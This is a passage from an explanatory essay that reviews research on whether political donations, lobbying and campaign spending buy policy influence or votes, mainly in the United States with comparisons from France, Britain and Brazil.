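Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that all these small donors also make influence harder to buy. In the 1990s a Senate race in California typically cost $24 million, compared with $2 million in a small state, but PACs gave only about $1 million more in California. Individuals supplied nearly all the rest. A candidate who can raise more from ordinary supporters doesn't need any particular interest group, so the group has little leverage.

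If giving were pure consumption, donors' gifts would be unrelated to their business. The economist Edoardo Teso tested this with company directors and executives, who supply 19% of federal campaign donations. According to Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, he found that their gifts to a member of Congress rise by 11% when the member joins a committee that matters to their company. Some of this giving is clearly strategic, but the increase is fairly small, which suggests that most of what executives give doesn't depend on committee seats.

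The theory's prediction that giving rises with wealth still seems right. In 2026 Musk spent about the same tiny share of his fortune on politics as the executives in the 2003 study gave of their pay. The match is probably a coincidence, since pay and wealth differ, but neither share looks large enough to be a serious attempt to buy the government. The theory's argument about leverage is weaker now that a few very rich people supply most of the outside money, because a candidate can't easily replace a hostile billionaire's spending with $100 gifts.

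### Uncertainty, free-riding and fear of voters

Even donors who want something may find that money rarely gets it. In Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics*, La Raja argues that the American system gives opponents of a new policy many chances to block it, and they need to succeed only once. He cites a study of lobbying in which resources accounted for less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Strong parties also make policy harder to buy, because their members have less freedom to make private deals.

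A very high return on successful lobbying can become an ordinary average return if few attempts succeed. Smith mentions a study that found a return of $220 for each dollar spent on lobbying. If only one attempt in 200 earned that much and the rest earned nothing, the average return would be $1.10. La Raja's argument also implies that money should be more effective at blocking laws than at passing them. His argument would be wrong if companies could buy new subsidies as easily as they protect old ones.

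Free-riding could keep spending low even if influence is cheap. Suppose ten equal companies would share the benefit of a tax cut. A company that lobbies for it pays the full cost but keeps only a tenth of the gain, so it will stop spending when another dollar brings the industry less than $10. Each company would also prefer that another one pay. Slate Star Codex argues that this is the main reason total spending is low, and applies the argument to billionaires and small donors as well as companies.

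If free-riding explains why companies spend so little on politics, they should spend much more on favours that only they will enjoy. Defence contracts are a good test, because each one goes to a particular company. Yet if 5% of the contracts' value was rent, defence firms got about $46 in rent for every dollar they spent on contributions and lobbying. Free-riding can explain some of the low spending in industries where companies want the same law, but it doesn't explain why defence firms spend so little to win contracts.

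Free-riding also doesn't stop someone who wants a result badly enough to pay for it alone. One reader of the essay noted that a few companies or people could afford the entire political system. Others replied that a company that tried to take over Washington would unite everybody else against it, including its competitors. Such opposition would also limit the power of money, but for a different reason than free-riding.

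Voters may also deter politicians from granting favours. Smith says that politicians worry about being seen as the "Senator from Enron", after the energy company that collapsed in scandal in 2001. La Raja adds that companies fear bad publicity too, and thinks this is why the vast majority had stayed out of super PACs. If fear of exposure limits spending, money should go to obscure provisions and hidden channels. The explanation would be wrong if companies asked for favours just as readily in public on well-known issues.

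Smith also suggested that most businesspeople are ashamed of gains they haven't earned. Parisi rejected this and thought the costs of competing for favours were enough to explain the low spending. Shame should discourage companies from seeking subsidies more than from defending themselves against regulation, and Smith does report that much lobbying is defensive. But this could equally be because, as La Raja points out, blocking a law is easier than passing one.

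### Does hidden money close the gap?

These theories all try to explain low spending, but spending may be higher than it looks. Contribution totals leave out lobbying, jobs for former officials, gifts to politicians' favoured charities, and dark money. A reader of Slate Star Codex argued that the big payments come after politicians leave office, as lobbying work and book deals.

Bombardini and Trebbi tried to add up as much of this as they could for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their total for 2015–16 averaged $7 million per company, including contributions, lobbying, politically motivated charity, the value of political connections and the votes a company can mobilise among its employees. They argue that this is not trivial, since the median company's figure of $2.6 million was about a quarter of what the median chief executive earned. They also find that the total amount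 of money in politics is growing.

But $7 million was only about 0.05% of revenue. The same companies typically spend 5–10% of revenue on research and a similar share on marketing, so even this much wider count puts political spending at no more than about a hundredth of either. Untraceable payments could be larger, but they would have to total billions of dollars in the defence industry alone to match the contest model's prediction. The paradox would mostly disappear if researchers found that officials, after leaving office, earned sums on that scale from industries they had helped.

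Bombardini and Trebbi also point out that records of payments cannot include threats that donors never had to carry out. If Chamon and Kaplan are right, even a complete record of spending would understate money's political influence.

### Average and marginal returns

Returns of thousands of dollars per dollar spent are averages, so they can make influence look cheap even when spending more would lose money. A company deciding whether to spend more cares about the marginal return, which is what the next dollar would bring. Suppose a company's first $100,000 pays for a lobbyist who wins it a $10 million tax break, and another $100,000 would bring only $50,000 more. The full $200,000 would return about $50 per dollar on average, but the company is right to stop at $100,000 because it would lose $50,000 on the rest.

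The same thing happens in the contest model. Each of two equal rivals spends r/4 of the prize's value for an even chance of winning it, so the average return is 2/r dollars per dollar spent. If r is 0.04, this is $50, about what oil and gas firms received. But the marginal return is only one dollar, so neither rival spends more. In Chamon and Kaplan's model the average return can even be infinite, because in a close race a group may get support from both candidates through threats alone and still have no reason to contribute.

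This explains why companies that already spend money on politics don't spend more, but not why so many spent nothing. If the first $100,000 brought in $10 million, companies without a PAC or a lobbyist should have spent it. Either most companies had nothing to gain from government, which is hard to believe of the Fortune 500, or their first dollar would have bought much less than it did for the successful companies.

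A very rich buyer's prospects depend on how well spending works at levels far above any that ordinary donors have tried. In the contest model, r measures how strongly relative spending affects the odds of winning. If r is 1, someone who spends 100 times as much as a single rival wins 99% of the time. If r is 0.04, the same spending wins about 55% of the time.

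## Do contributions and lobbying change what governments do?

If influence is cheap, it should be easiest to see in lobbying and contributions to sitting legislators, because neither depends on winning over voters, which is uncertain.

### Votes in Congress

Researchers have mostly looked for influence in roll-call votes, where each legislator's vote is public. A typical study tests whether legislators who received more from dairy PACs were more likely to vote for dairy subsidies, after controlling for factors such as party and ideology. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed 36 of these studies. In about three-quarters of the estimates, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

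Stratmann, who studied the sugar vote, pooled the same studies in 2005. According to Weschle, Stratmann rejected the hypothesis that contributions have no effect on votes.

These two results are compatible. A modest effect is easy to miss in a House of 435 members, so most single estimates are not statistically significant. But if contributions never mattered, only about 2.5% of estimates would be significant in the donors' favour by chance. In the 34 studies for which the 2003 review gives full counts, 124 of 472 estimates (26%) were significant in the donors' favour, about ten times what chance would produce.

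Pooling can't remove a bias that the studies share, though. Donors tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes money look more powerful than it is. Roscoe and Jenkins (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting*, pooled more than 350 tests and found that studies were less likely to report an effect if they controlled for legislators' ideology. After allowing for such modelling choices, they concluded that contributions affected about a third of roll-call votes. Bias can also hide a real effect. If donors concentrate on legislators who might vote against them, the recipients may still be less friendly than colleagues who got nothing.

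The results also depend on which votes the researchers chose. Seven of the 34 studies covered a wide variety of issues, and only 15% of their estimates were significant in the donors' favour. The other 27 mostly looked at one or two subjects, such as farm subsidies or trucking, and 42% of their estimates were significant in the donors' favour. Some of this gap may exist because researchers pick subjects where they already suspect influence, but one would also expect a gap if money matters more on narrow questions.

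Ansolabehere and colleagues did their own analysis of the House from 1978 to 1994, using scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber picks 12 to 20 important bills in each Congress and scores each member from 0 to 100 by how often they voted its way. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher, and an extra $50,000 from labour PACs with a score about 6 points lower. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than 30 points.

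They then compared each legislator's scores over time, which largely removes the problem that donors give to legislators who already agree with them. The effect of money disappeared in this comparison, and legislators who started to receive more from companies did not become noticeably more pro-business. Scores from five other groups, including unions and environmentalists, gave similar results.

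This is good evidence that contributions don't change a legislator's general outlook, but weaker evidence about single favours, because one clause that helped a company would hardly affect a score based on a dozen or more major bills. In 2002 Stratmann also compared each legislator's votes with their own earlier ones, but he used two votes on the same piece of financial regulation. All six of his estimates showed that contributions had an effect.

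### What roll-call votes miss

Roll-call votes are public, so legislators take a risk if they use them to reward a donor. Powell (2006), in *The Influence of Campaign Contributions on the Content and Passage of Bills*, argues that influence is more likely earlier, when legislators decide what a bill will say and whether it will come to a vote. Tom Loftus, a former Speaker of the Wisconsin Assembly, thought that special interests gave money mainly to keep things as they were. Researchers may have no vote to study when special interests succeed in preventing change.

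Roll-call studies also assume that money influences the legislator who receives it. A former speaker from another state told Powell that money instead works through party leaders, who tell their members, "Our good friends need our help on this bill." Members who received nothing from the donor then vote the same way as members who did, so comparing the two groups shows no effect.

Influence can also be hard to detect when donors oppose each other. If banks and insurers both give heavily on opposite sides of a dispute over a rule, neither may seem to gain anything, even though either might lose if it stopped giving.

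Powell tried to get around these problems by surveying state legislators directly in 2002. Only 13% said that contributions had no effect on bills. The 2,982 respondents rated the influence of contributions on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "completely determined", and the average answer was 3.3, slightly below the midpoint. These ratings are only opinions, and legislators have some reason to play down the influence of money, but the ratings suggest that money matters more than the roll-call studies imply. Powell also cites a 1990 study by Hall and Wayman, which found that contributions seemed to buy legislators' time and effort in committee.

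### Does money open doors?

The cleanest evidence on access comes from an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016). In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 House members from one party who had not cosponsored the bill, and asked each office to meet about a dozen of the group's local members.

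All of these local members had given money to political campaigns. In 64 emails, chosen at random, CREDO described the members as "local campaign donors", and in the other 127 it called them "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same.

| Who agreed to meet the group | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
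| Any senior official, including deputy chiefs of staff and legislative directors | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, and that difference could easily be due to chance. But they were much more likely to meet somebody powerful, which happened in eight of 64 offices (12.5%), compared with three of 127 (2.4%) in the comparison group. These numbers are small, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The result for members of Congress alone is less certain.

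The experiment probably understates what a big donor can get, because the emails named no one and didn't say that anyone had given to the legislator being contacted. But some offices may have taken the mention of donors as a sign that the group was serious about the bill. The experiment also can't show whether access changes policy. The same share of legislators in both groups cosponsored the bill during the study, but only nine did so in total, which is too few to reveal an effect.

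Companies behave as if access is worth paying for. Fouirnaies and Hall (2014), in *The financial incumbency advantage*, compared districts where a party had narrowly won a seat with districts where it had narrowly lost. These districts should be alike in most other ways, so a difference in later donations probably comes from holding the seat. Winning raised the party's share of donations at the next election by 20 to 25 percentage points. Fouirnaies and Hall attribute this mainly to interest groups that want access, especially those in heavily regulated industries.

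Myers, Silfa and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?*, using more than 86,000 elections up to 2022. In Congress, the advantage fell from about 24 points before 2010 to about 15 afterwards, because individual donors almost stopped favouring whoever held the seat. Corporate PACs continued to favour them. Winning a seat in Congress raised a party's share of corporate PAC money by 49 points before 2010 and about 65 afterwards, although a different method that combined federal and state offices showed no change.

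Incumbents had also become easier to beat, so companies were not just backing safe winners. They seem to value access as much as ever. Their contributions reflect what they think they are buying. They could be wrong, but it would be surprising if so many had kept paying for decades and got nothing.

In *Systemic and Sequential Links between Campaign Donations and Lobbying* (2024), Kim, Stuckatz and Wolters Freiheyt compared companies that had donated to a politician with similar companies that hadn't, using over 75 million US lobbying and contribution records going back to 1999. Politicians were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to be involved in a bill that a company lobbied on if the company had previously donated to them. The difference grew over time and was largest for committee work.

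But companies may be good at predicting which legislators will matter, such as those who will write next year's tax bill. If companies donate to those legislators, the study would find a difference even if the money changed nothing. The researchers say companies do choose legislators this way. The figure is therefore better evidence of how companies combine donations with lobbying than of the effect of a donation.

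According to Copenhagen Business School's *New study shows that firms systematically donate to politicians*, only 5% of US listed companies both donate to politicians and lobby, but they account for 89% of the money spent on donations and lobbying.

### What does a dollar of lobbying return?

The $220 return on each dollar of lobbying that Smith cited comes from a 2004 tax holiday. The American Jobs Creation Act temporarily let US companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of no more than 5.25%, instead of the normal 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared what companies spent lobbying for this provision with what it saved them. The drug company Eli Lilly, for example, reported spending $8.5 million on lobbying for the tax break and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms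 lobby?* (2009).

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied all the federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007–2008, along with the energy industry's lobbying. She found an average return on lobbying of a little over 130%, compared with 22,000% for the tax holiday. According to a summary published by the London School of Economics, lobbying raised a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05%.

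Most of the difference comes from how much of the gain each study attributes to lobbying. Alexander and colleagues divided the whole tax saving by the cost of lobbying. That gives the true return only if the law was certain to pass with the lobbying and certain to fail without it. Kang estimated how much lobbying changed a policy's chances of passing, and included policies that failed.

Kang's method gives a very different estimate of the return on lobbying for the tax holiday. The companies that lobbied for it spent about $283 million and saved about $62.5 billion. Nobody knows how much their lobbying raised the law's chance of passing. If it raised the chance by ten percentage points, it was worth $6.25 billion to them, or about $22 per dollar spent. If it raised the chance by only half a point, they roughly broke even.

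Companies that hadn't lobbied could use the tax holiday too, and they brought home about 30% of the money. They were free riders who got the tax savings without paying for the lobbying.

The tax holiday was also an unusual case. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are normal, because it is usually impossible to measure what a company gained from lobbying. According to a radio report from WFIT (2012), some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

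Kang's method shows how a tiny effect can be profitable. If a policy is worth $1 billion to a company, raising its chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points is worth $500,000, so the company gains if it spends less than that. Her study comes close to a proper test of Ansolabehere's theory of normal returns, because it counts failures as well as successes. A return of 130% is higher than most investments earn, but far below the thousands of dollars per dollar spent in the best-known examples.

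The estimate could be too low because it measures only whether a policy passed. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang says that lobbying might also keep policies off the agenda, and that its effect on the content of laws needs more research. Her estimate would not include a company's success in changing a clause in a bill that was going to pass anyway.

Returns also depend on which legislators the lobbyist can reach. In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, De Figueiredo and Silverman studied universities that lobbied for earmarks, sums that Congress sets aside for a named recipient. Universities with a senator on the Senate's spending committee gained an average of $11 to $17 in earmarks for each dollar they spent on lobbying. Those represented on neither chamber's spending committee gained roughly nothing from lobbying. Lobbying seems to have worked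 only where a legislator had both the power to grant the earmark and a reason to help.

It also seems easier to stop a law than to pass one, which fits La Raja's argument. In 2009 Congress considered a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, and companies on both sides lobbied heavily. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research showing that lobbying by companies that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by companies that expected to gain. Overall, the lobbying may have cut the bill's chance of passing by as much as 12 percentage points, and the bill never became law. It was one of the most closely watched bills of its time, so publicity doesn't always protect a bill from its opponents.

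### Which policies are easiest to buy?

If legislators are mainly afraid of being noticed, donors should get more from them when fewer people are watching. Weschle describes a 2019 study by Kaplan and colleagues that tested this using natural disasters, which draw press and public attention away from Congress. Contributions had no relationship to how legislators voted in normal times, but after a disaster legislators were more likely to vote the way their donors wanted.

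Other studies find favours in decisions that voters rarely see. When a lobbying group hosts a fundraiser for a senator, the senator is more likely to introduce committee amendments whose wording closely resembles the group's own. Nuclear power companies that donate face less monitoring from regulators. These are correlations, and groups may well hold fundraisers for senators who already agree with them, but several studies of different decisions find a similar pattern.

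The favours can be quite small. Tulane University's *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency took fewer enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act against companies that had donated to candidates in close elections than against companies that hadn't. The donors' fines were also 4.4% lower, though the agency was just as likely to investigate them.

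Government contracts are a bigger prize, and the evidence on them is clearest outside the United States. In Brazil, companies that gave to winning candidates from the governing party received contracts worth many times their donations. In Colombia, donors to winning mayors got more municipal contracts than donors to the runners-up, especially where contribution limits were looser. Perhaps the most convincing evidence comes from Lithuania, where companies that donated had an advantage in winning public contracts that disappeared after the country banned corporate donations.

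Money can also affect broader policies. After *Citizens United* removed bans on independent corporate spending in some US states, corporate tax rates in those states fell relative to rates in states that had never had a ban. But this may have happened because the spending changed who won elections rather than persuading people already in office.

Share prices have mostly not reacted to changes in the rules on political money, which suggests that the money is not extremely valuable to companies. The share prices of companies that had given soft money did not fall when Congress unexpectedly banned it, and those of politically active companies did not rise unusually after *Citizens United*. A study by Fowler and colleagues of close elections ruled out effects larger than 0.3% of a company's value from any single race.

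These results make enormous returns unlikely for most donors, but they don't rule out profitable favours. For a company worth $50 billion, 0.3% is $150 million, so a $10 million favour in return for a few thousand dollars would be too small to detect. Some evidence suggests that investors value lobbying more than contributions. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* examines a US law that tightened lobbying rules and concludes that such laws can lower share prices.

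A company can most easily buy decisions that matter a great deal to it and very little to anyone else, such as the wording of a clause, a contract or the size of a fine. These decisions can be cheap to influence because only a few officials need to agree, voters are unlikely to notice, and there may be no organised opponent. On well-known issues, legislators have their party and voters to think about, so contributions count for much less and influence can be very expensive. Once a company has the few hidden favours it needs, there may therefore be little else its money can reliably buy.

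A person worth $500 billion would probably have more success persuading an agency to enforce a famous law leniently than persuading Congress to repeal it.

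## How many votes does campaign spending buy?

A donor who can't persuade the people in office can try to replace them by paying for a campaign. Winners often spend more than losers, but this doesn't show that the money won the votes. Donors like to back candidates who already look strong, which creates what researchers call a selection problem. A popular candidate would raise more money and win more votes even if every advertisement were useless.

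### Incumbents who spend more do worse

The selection problem can even make money look harmful. Jacobson's *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* found that spending by challengers affected the 1972 and 1974 results much more than spending by incumbents. His later study, *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections* (Jacobson 1990), described the same pattern across eight elections. Challengers who spent more got more votes, but incumbents who spent more got fewer votes and lost more often.

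Comparing spending with votes can wrongly suggest that campaigning loses incumbents votes. An incumbent with no serious opponent hardly needs to spend anything, while one in danger raises as much as possible and may lose anyway. For challengers, the same comparison exaggerates the effect of spending, because donors give most to those who seem to have a chance, and these challengers would have done fairly well with less money.

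Jacobson thought part of the difference was real. Members of Congress spend their whole term telling voters about their work, so the official campaign adds little. Most challengers start out unknown, and voters are reluctant to choose somebody they know nothing about.

One way around the selection problem is to find an instrument, something that changes how much a candidate spends but has no other connection with the votes. In 1988, Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno used an incumbent's spending at the previous election, which they treated as a measure of the incumbent's inclination to raise money. They estimated that in 1978 an extra $100,000 gained a challenger 4.9 percentage points of the vote and an incumbent 4.5 points. A simple comparison put the incumbent's gain at only 0.2 points.

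Jacobson wasn't convinced, because an incumbent who spent heavily last time against a strong opponent may still be vulnerable for the same reasons, which makes past spending a flawed instrument. The result also didn't hold in other years. When he applied the method to 1986, $100,000 in 1978 prices was worth 2.9 points to a challenger and 0.9 to an incumbent. And if money helped incumbents as much as Green and Krasno thought, few would ever lose. By their estimate, $180,000 could turn a near-defeat into a win with 60% of the vote. Two-thirds of the incumbents who lost between 1978 and 1986 had spent more than that, and on average they lost by less than three points.

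Jacobson also used a 1986 poll that tracked how the same voters' intentions changed over the last six weeks of the campaign. Measuring these changes removes much of the advantage that a popular challenger starts with. The challenger's spending still explained far more of the change than the incumbent's did.

The political scientist Alan Gerber used other instruments in a 1998 study of Senate elections, including candidates' personal wealth, since rich candidates can pay for their own campaigns. He found that an extra dollar of spending had roughly the same effect for incumbents and challengers, and that in an average race incumbents' spending advantage raised their vote share by 6%. But wealth is an imperfect instrument too, because a rich candidate may also have useful connections or a well-known business, which could win votes without any spending. Jacobson doubted that anyone would find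 a good instrument, because almost anything that affects donations also affects votes.

In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, Levitt (1994) studied House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' charm and the district's usual politics stayed the same, so they can't explain a change in the vote when a challenger spent more the second time. His estimates of the effect of challengers' spending were about a tenth of earlier ones, and he concluded that money had an extremely small effect whoever spent it.

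Levitt's estimate may be too low for newcomers because it comes from rematches, in which voters already know the challenger. If money mainly helps unknown candidates become known, it should help least in a rematch. His result is still good evidence that earlier studies overestimated the effect of money.

### Neighbours who see different advertisements

More recent research on television advertising relies on the borders between American media markets. Regulators divide the country into these markets, each with its own local stations, and campaigns buy advertising for a whole market at a time. Two neighbouring counties in the same state can therefore see very different amounts of advertising just because a market border runs between them. Fayette and Shelby Counties in Illinois, for example, are both rural and have about 22,000 people each, but they belong to different markets. Campaigns are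 unlikely to base their advertising on a few small counties at the edge of a market, so the difference in advertising between neighbours is close to random.

In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Spenkuch and Toniatti applied this method to the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. When the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares moved by about half a percentage point in that candidate's favor.

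*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) extended the method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. In a simple comparison of counties, a presidential candidate who ran 100 more advertisements than the opponent in the last two months got an extra 0.158 points of the vote. When the comparison was between neighbouring counties across a border, the gain was 0.018 points, about a ninth as much. The difference probably arose because campaigns advertised where they were already doing well.

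The effects were larger for less prominent offices.

| Office | Vote share gained from 100 more advertisements than the opponent |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02 points |
| Senator | 0.04 points |
| Governor | 0.06 points |
| House member | 0.08 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19 points |
| State treasurer | 0.35 points |

The same advantage in advertising helped candidates for state treasurer almost 20 times as much as it helped candidates for president. Sides and colleagues think this is because voters know less about candidates for lower offices. In national surveys from 2000 to 2016, only 1% of people couldn't give an opinion of the presidential candidates, compared with 20% for Senate candidates and 31% for House candidates.

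The two studies disagree about why advertising works. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared voters who lived close to a border and found that advertising changed who turned out. Where Democrats advertised more, registered Democrats became more likely to vote relative to registered Republicans, while total turnout hardly changed. Sides and colleagues found no such effect in their border counties and concluded that advertising mostly changed people's minds. Their finding that the effect of advertising varies widely between offices supports this conclusion, because Democrats who turn out in response to one candidate's advertisement can vote for every Democrat on the ballot. But they also studied a broader set of races, and turnout may matter more in presidential elections.

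### What 49 field experiments found

Randomised trials deal with selection more directly. A campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by letter, by phone or in person, and researchers compare their votes with those of similar voters it did not contact. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such studies and added nine of their own. Their best estimate is that such contact has zero average effect on which candidate people choose in a US general election.

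The 40 earlier studies suggest that contact in the two months before an election changes about one vote in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. The true effect may be even smaller than one in 800, since Kalla and Broockman heard of at least five more experiments that found no effect and that nobody had written up.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran their own experiments in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a group that sends canvassers door to door. Voters first joined online surveys that covered many subjects, so that they wouldn't connect the surveys with the canvassing. Canvassers then visited these voters and talked to some of them, chosen at random, about the candidates, while the others heard an unrelated message. Later surveys asked both groups about their votes. In the final two months of the 2016 campaign, the conversations about the candidates had no measurable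 effect on average.

These canvassers were able to win votes in some campaigns. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In North Carolina in 2016, they raised turnout by nearly two points, or roughly one extra voter for every 50 people they canvassed. It seems much easier to get a supporter to vote than to change an opponent's mind.

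Kalla and Broockman found several exceptions to their general result. One is contact long before the election, which often works at first but then wears off. The table shows the four campaigns in which researchers measured this.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured again later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 points | −0.7 | +1.6 |
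| Television, governor of Texas | +5.4 points | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | +5.9 points | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | +5.8 points | +1.9 | Not tested |

Only the figures in the first column are clearly different from zero. In the Texas experiment, Rick Perry's campaign for governor let researchers randomly choose when its advertisements would start in 18 media markets. The effect disappeared within a week or two. A donor who pays for advertising a year before an election may therefore see a large rise in the polls that has disappeared by election day.

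Another exception is when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the other side spends heavily on finding voters who would mind. In one such experiment, letters moved the targeted voters by about four points. But the campaign had found its targets through a survey that most people don't answer, so it couldn't have reached many more of them. Working America also seems to have persuaded some voters in 2016 after using its own earlier experiments to choose whom to visit, although that evidence isn't from a randomised trial. The estimated effect was also large when candidates knocked on doors themselves, but it is very uncertain, and a candidate can visit only a limited number of homes.

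Campaign contact also worked in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't just follow a party label. Kalla and Broockman think the party label is the main reason contact had zero effect in general elections. By the autumn most voters have heard the main arguments and returned to their usual party, so they learn nothing new from another leaflet.

According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, Gerber tested campaign mailings in five state and local elections and found that they helped challengers but did almost nothing for incumbents. This agrees with Jacobson's account of unknown challengers. However, Kalla and Broockman include four of Gerber's mail trials in their general-election results, and the margin of error for each includes zero.

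Survey experiments on advertisements also find small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed people campaign advertisements and then asked about the candidates. They reported in 2020 that the effects were small regardless of who paid for the advertisement, what it said or who saw it, which suggests that campaigns gain little from the carefully targeted messages consultants sell.

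A Canadian team repeated the exercise during the 2025 federal election, with 3,346 participants and 15 advertisements. Seeing an advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.02 points on a five-point scale, and their stated chance of voting for the party by 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. The participants came disproportionately from Quebec and saw text and pictures rather than video, so this is only modest evidence about Canada as a whole, but it suggests that weak persuasion isn't unique to America's two-party system.

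All these experiments measure the effect of one more message on people who are already living through a campaign. They don't show what would happen to a candidate who had no campaign, or whether better messages, perhaps ones written by AI, would persuade more people. Kalla and Broockman also point out that candidates can win votes by changing their positions or getting better news coverage.

### Countries with cheaper campaigns

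Some of the best evidence that money wins votes comes from countries where candidates spend very little. *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, 2020) covers French parliamentary elections from 1993 to 2017 and British ones from 1997 to 2017. Both countries cap candidates' spending and ban political advertising on television and radio. A French candidate in a district of 100,000 people could spend up to about €53,000, and a British candidate in a town with 70,000 voters could spend up to about £13,000 in 2017.

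In these small campaigns, a candidate who spent another €500 to €1,000 gained about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. To check that the money was responsible, Bekkouche and colleagues used a 1995 French law that banned donations from companies and other organisations. Only some candidates had relied on these donations in 1993, so the ban cut some budgets much more than others in the unexpected election of 1997. Among candidates of the same party, those who lost more money did worse at the polls, by about as much as the other estimates predicted. The ban is a better instrument than most because the candidates didn't choose it and had little time to prepare for it.

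An extra vote cost between €2 and €93, depending on the party, the year and the country. The price was up to ten times higher for extreme parties than for mainstream ones. Far-right candidates gained more votes per euro in districts where voting for the far right carried less stigma, so some of the high price probably reflects voters who had already ruled these parties out.

In *It Takes Money to Make MPs* (2025), Cagé and Dewitte studied British general elections from 1857 to 2017. They compared the same candidates across different elections and constituencies, and adjusted for factors such as age, occupation and local population. When a candidate's share of total spending in a constituency rose by one percentage point, their votes rose by 1.1%, or about 220 votes for a candidate with 20,000.

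They do not present this as the effect of money. Their method removes the effect of a candidate's lasting qualities, such as charisma, but a candidate who is becoming more popular may attract both more money and more votes. They focus more on how the relationship has changed. In the 1860s and 1870s, the average candidate spent 27 years of a household's earnings, and by the most recent elections this had fallen to about two months. Yet the link between spending and votes grew stronger from the 1880s until the late twentieth century, then weakened in the early 2000s. So a fall in total spending doesn't mean a spending advantage has stopped mattering.

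Evidence from Brazil covers whole campaigns. Weschle describes a study by Avis and co-authors that compared mayoral elections in places on either side of a cut-off in the legal spending limits. Where the limit was higher, candidates spent more, and incumbents and candidates from the major parties were more likely to win. In these places, fewer people ran, votes were more concentrated on the leading candidates, and politicians were more likely to be wealthy and male. Higher limits may have affected results partly by discouraging people from running, which no experiment with leaflets could detect.

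Spending caps don't always have such clear effects. *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes* (Broberg, Pons and Tricaud, 2022) compares French districts just above and below 9,000 inhabitants. Above that size, candidates face a spending limit and can claim their expenses back from the state. In elections for departmental councils, these rules hurt incumbents and helped new candidates, but the effect seems to have come from the public money rather than the cap.

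### Is the old consensus wrong?

Weschle argues that findings like these have overturned the belief that campaign money hardly matters. Some of his evidence comes from changes in American law. One study used the shift in money between the parties after states banned corporate contributions. It found that a party whose share of contributions rose by one percentage point gained half a point in its share of seats. Other studies found that in states where *Citizens United* removed a ban on independent spending by corporations, spending rose sharply, especially for Republicans, and Republican candidates' chance of winning rose by three to four percentage points.

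These studies have an advantage over the experiments because they measure what happens when large amounts of money enter or leave politics. They include the effects of advertising, turnout work and hiring staff, as well as any effect on who decides to run. They also measure election results rather than survey answers.

But they are less at odds with the experiments than they seem. A rise of three or four percentage points in the chance of winning is a much smaller effect than the same rise in vote share. If a few races in every hundred are nearly tied, a gain of well under one point in vote share could change that many results. Weschle accepts that personal contact and online advertising persuade few people.

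His strongest evidence is on television, where the two sides differ mostly in the precision of their estimates. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that 22 extra advertisements per person raised a candidate's vote share by about a quarter of a percentage point. Kalla and Broockman's average for mail, television and online advertising close to a general election is also about a quarter of a point, but with a margin of error from roughly −0.3 to +0.8. They reasonably call this zero, since their experiments can't detect an effect that small, though a border study with thousands of counties can.

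Campaign contact can be worth paying for even if it persuades almost nobody, because each contact is so cheap that it might still win votes at ordinary prices. Suppose a leaflet costs 50 cents to print and deliver. If one leaflet in 800 changes a vote, each vote costs $400, and if one in 175 does, each costs about $90. Sides and colleagues estimate that a vote won through television costs about $365 in a presidential election, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. Spenkuch and Toniatti put the presidential figure at about $170.

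### Why the effects seem to vary so much

Much spending has little visible effect because the other side spends too. Before the 2008 election, Barack Obama and John McCain together spent an estimated $366 million on television advertisements. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that these affected about 2.2 million voting decisions, at about $170 for each. But the two candidates' gains partly cancelled out. If Obama had advertised only as much as McCain, his lead would have shrunk by a little over half a million votes, far less than his winning margin.

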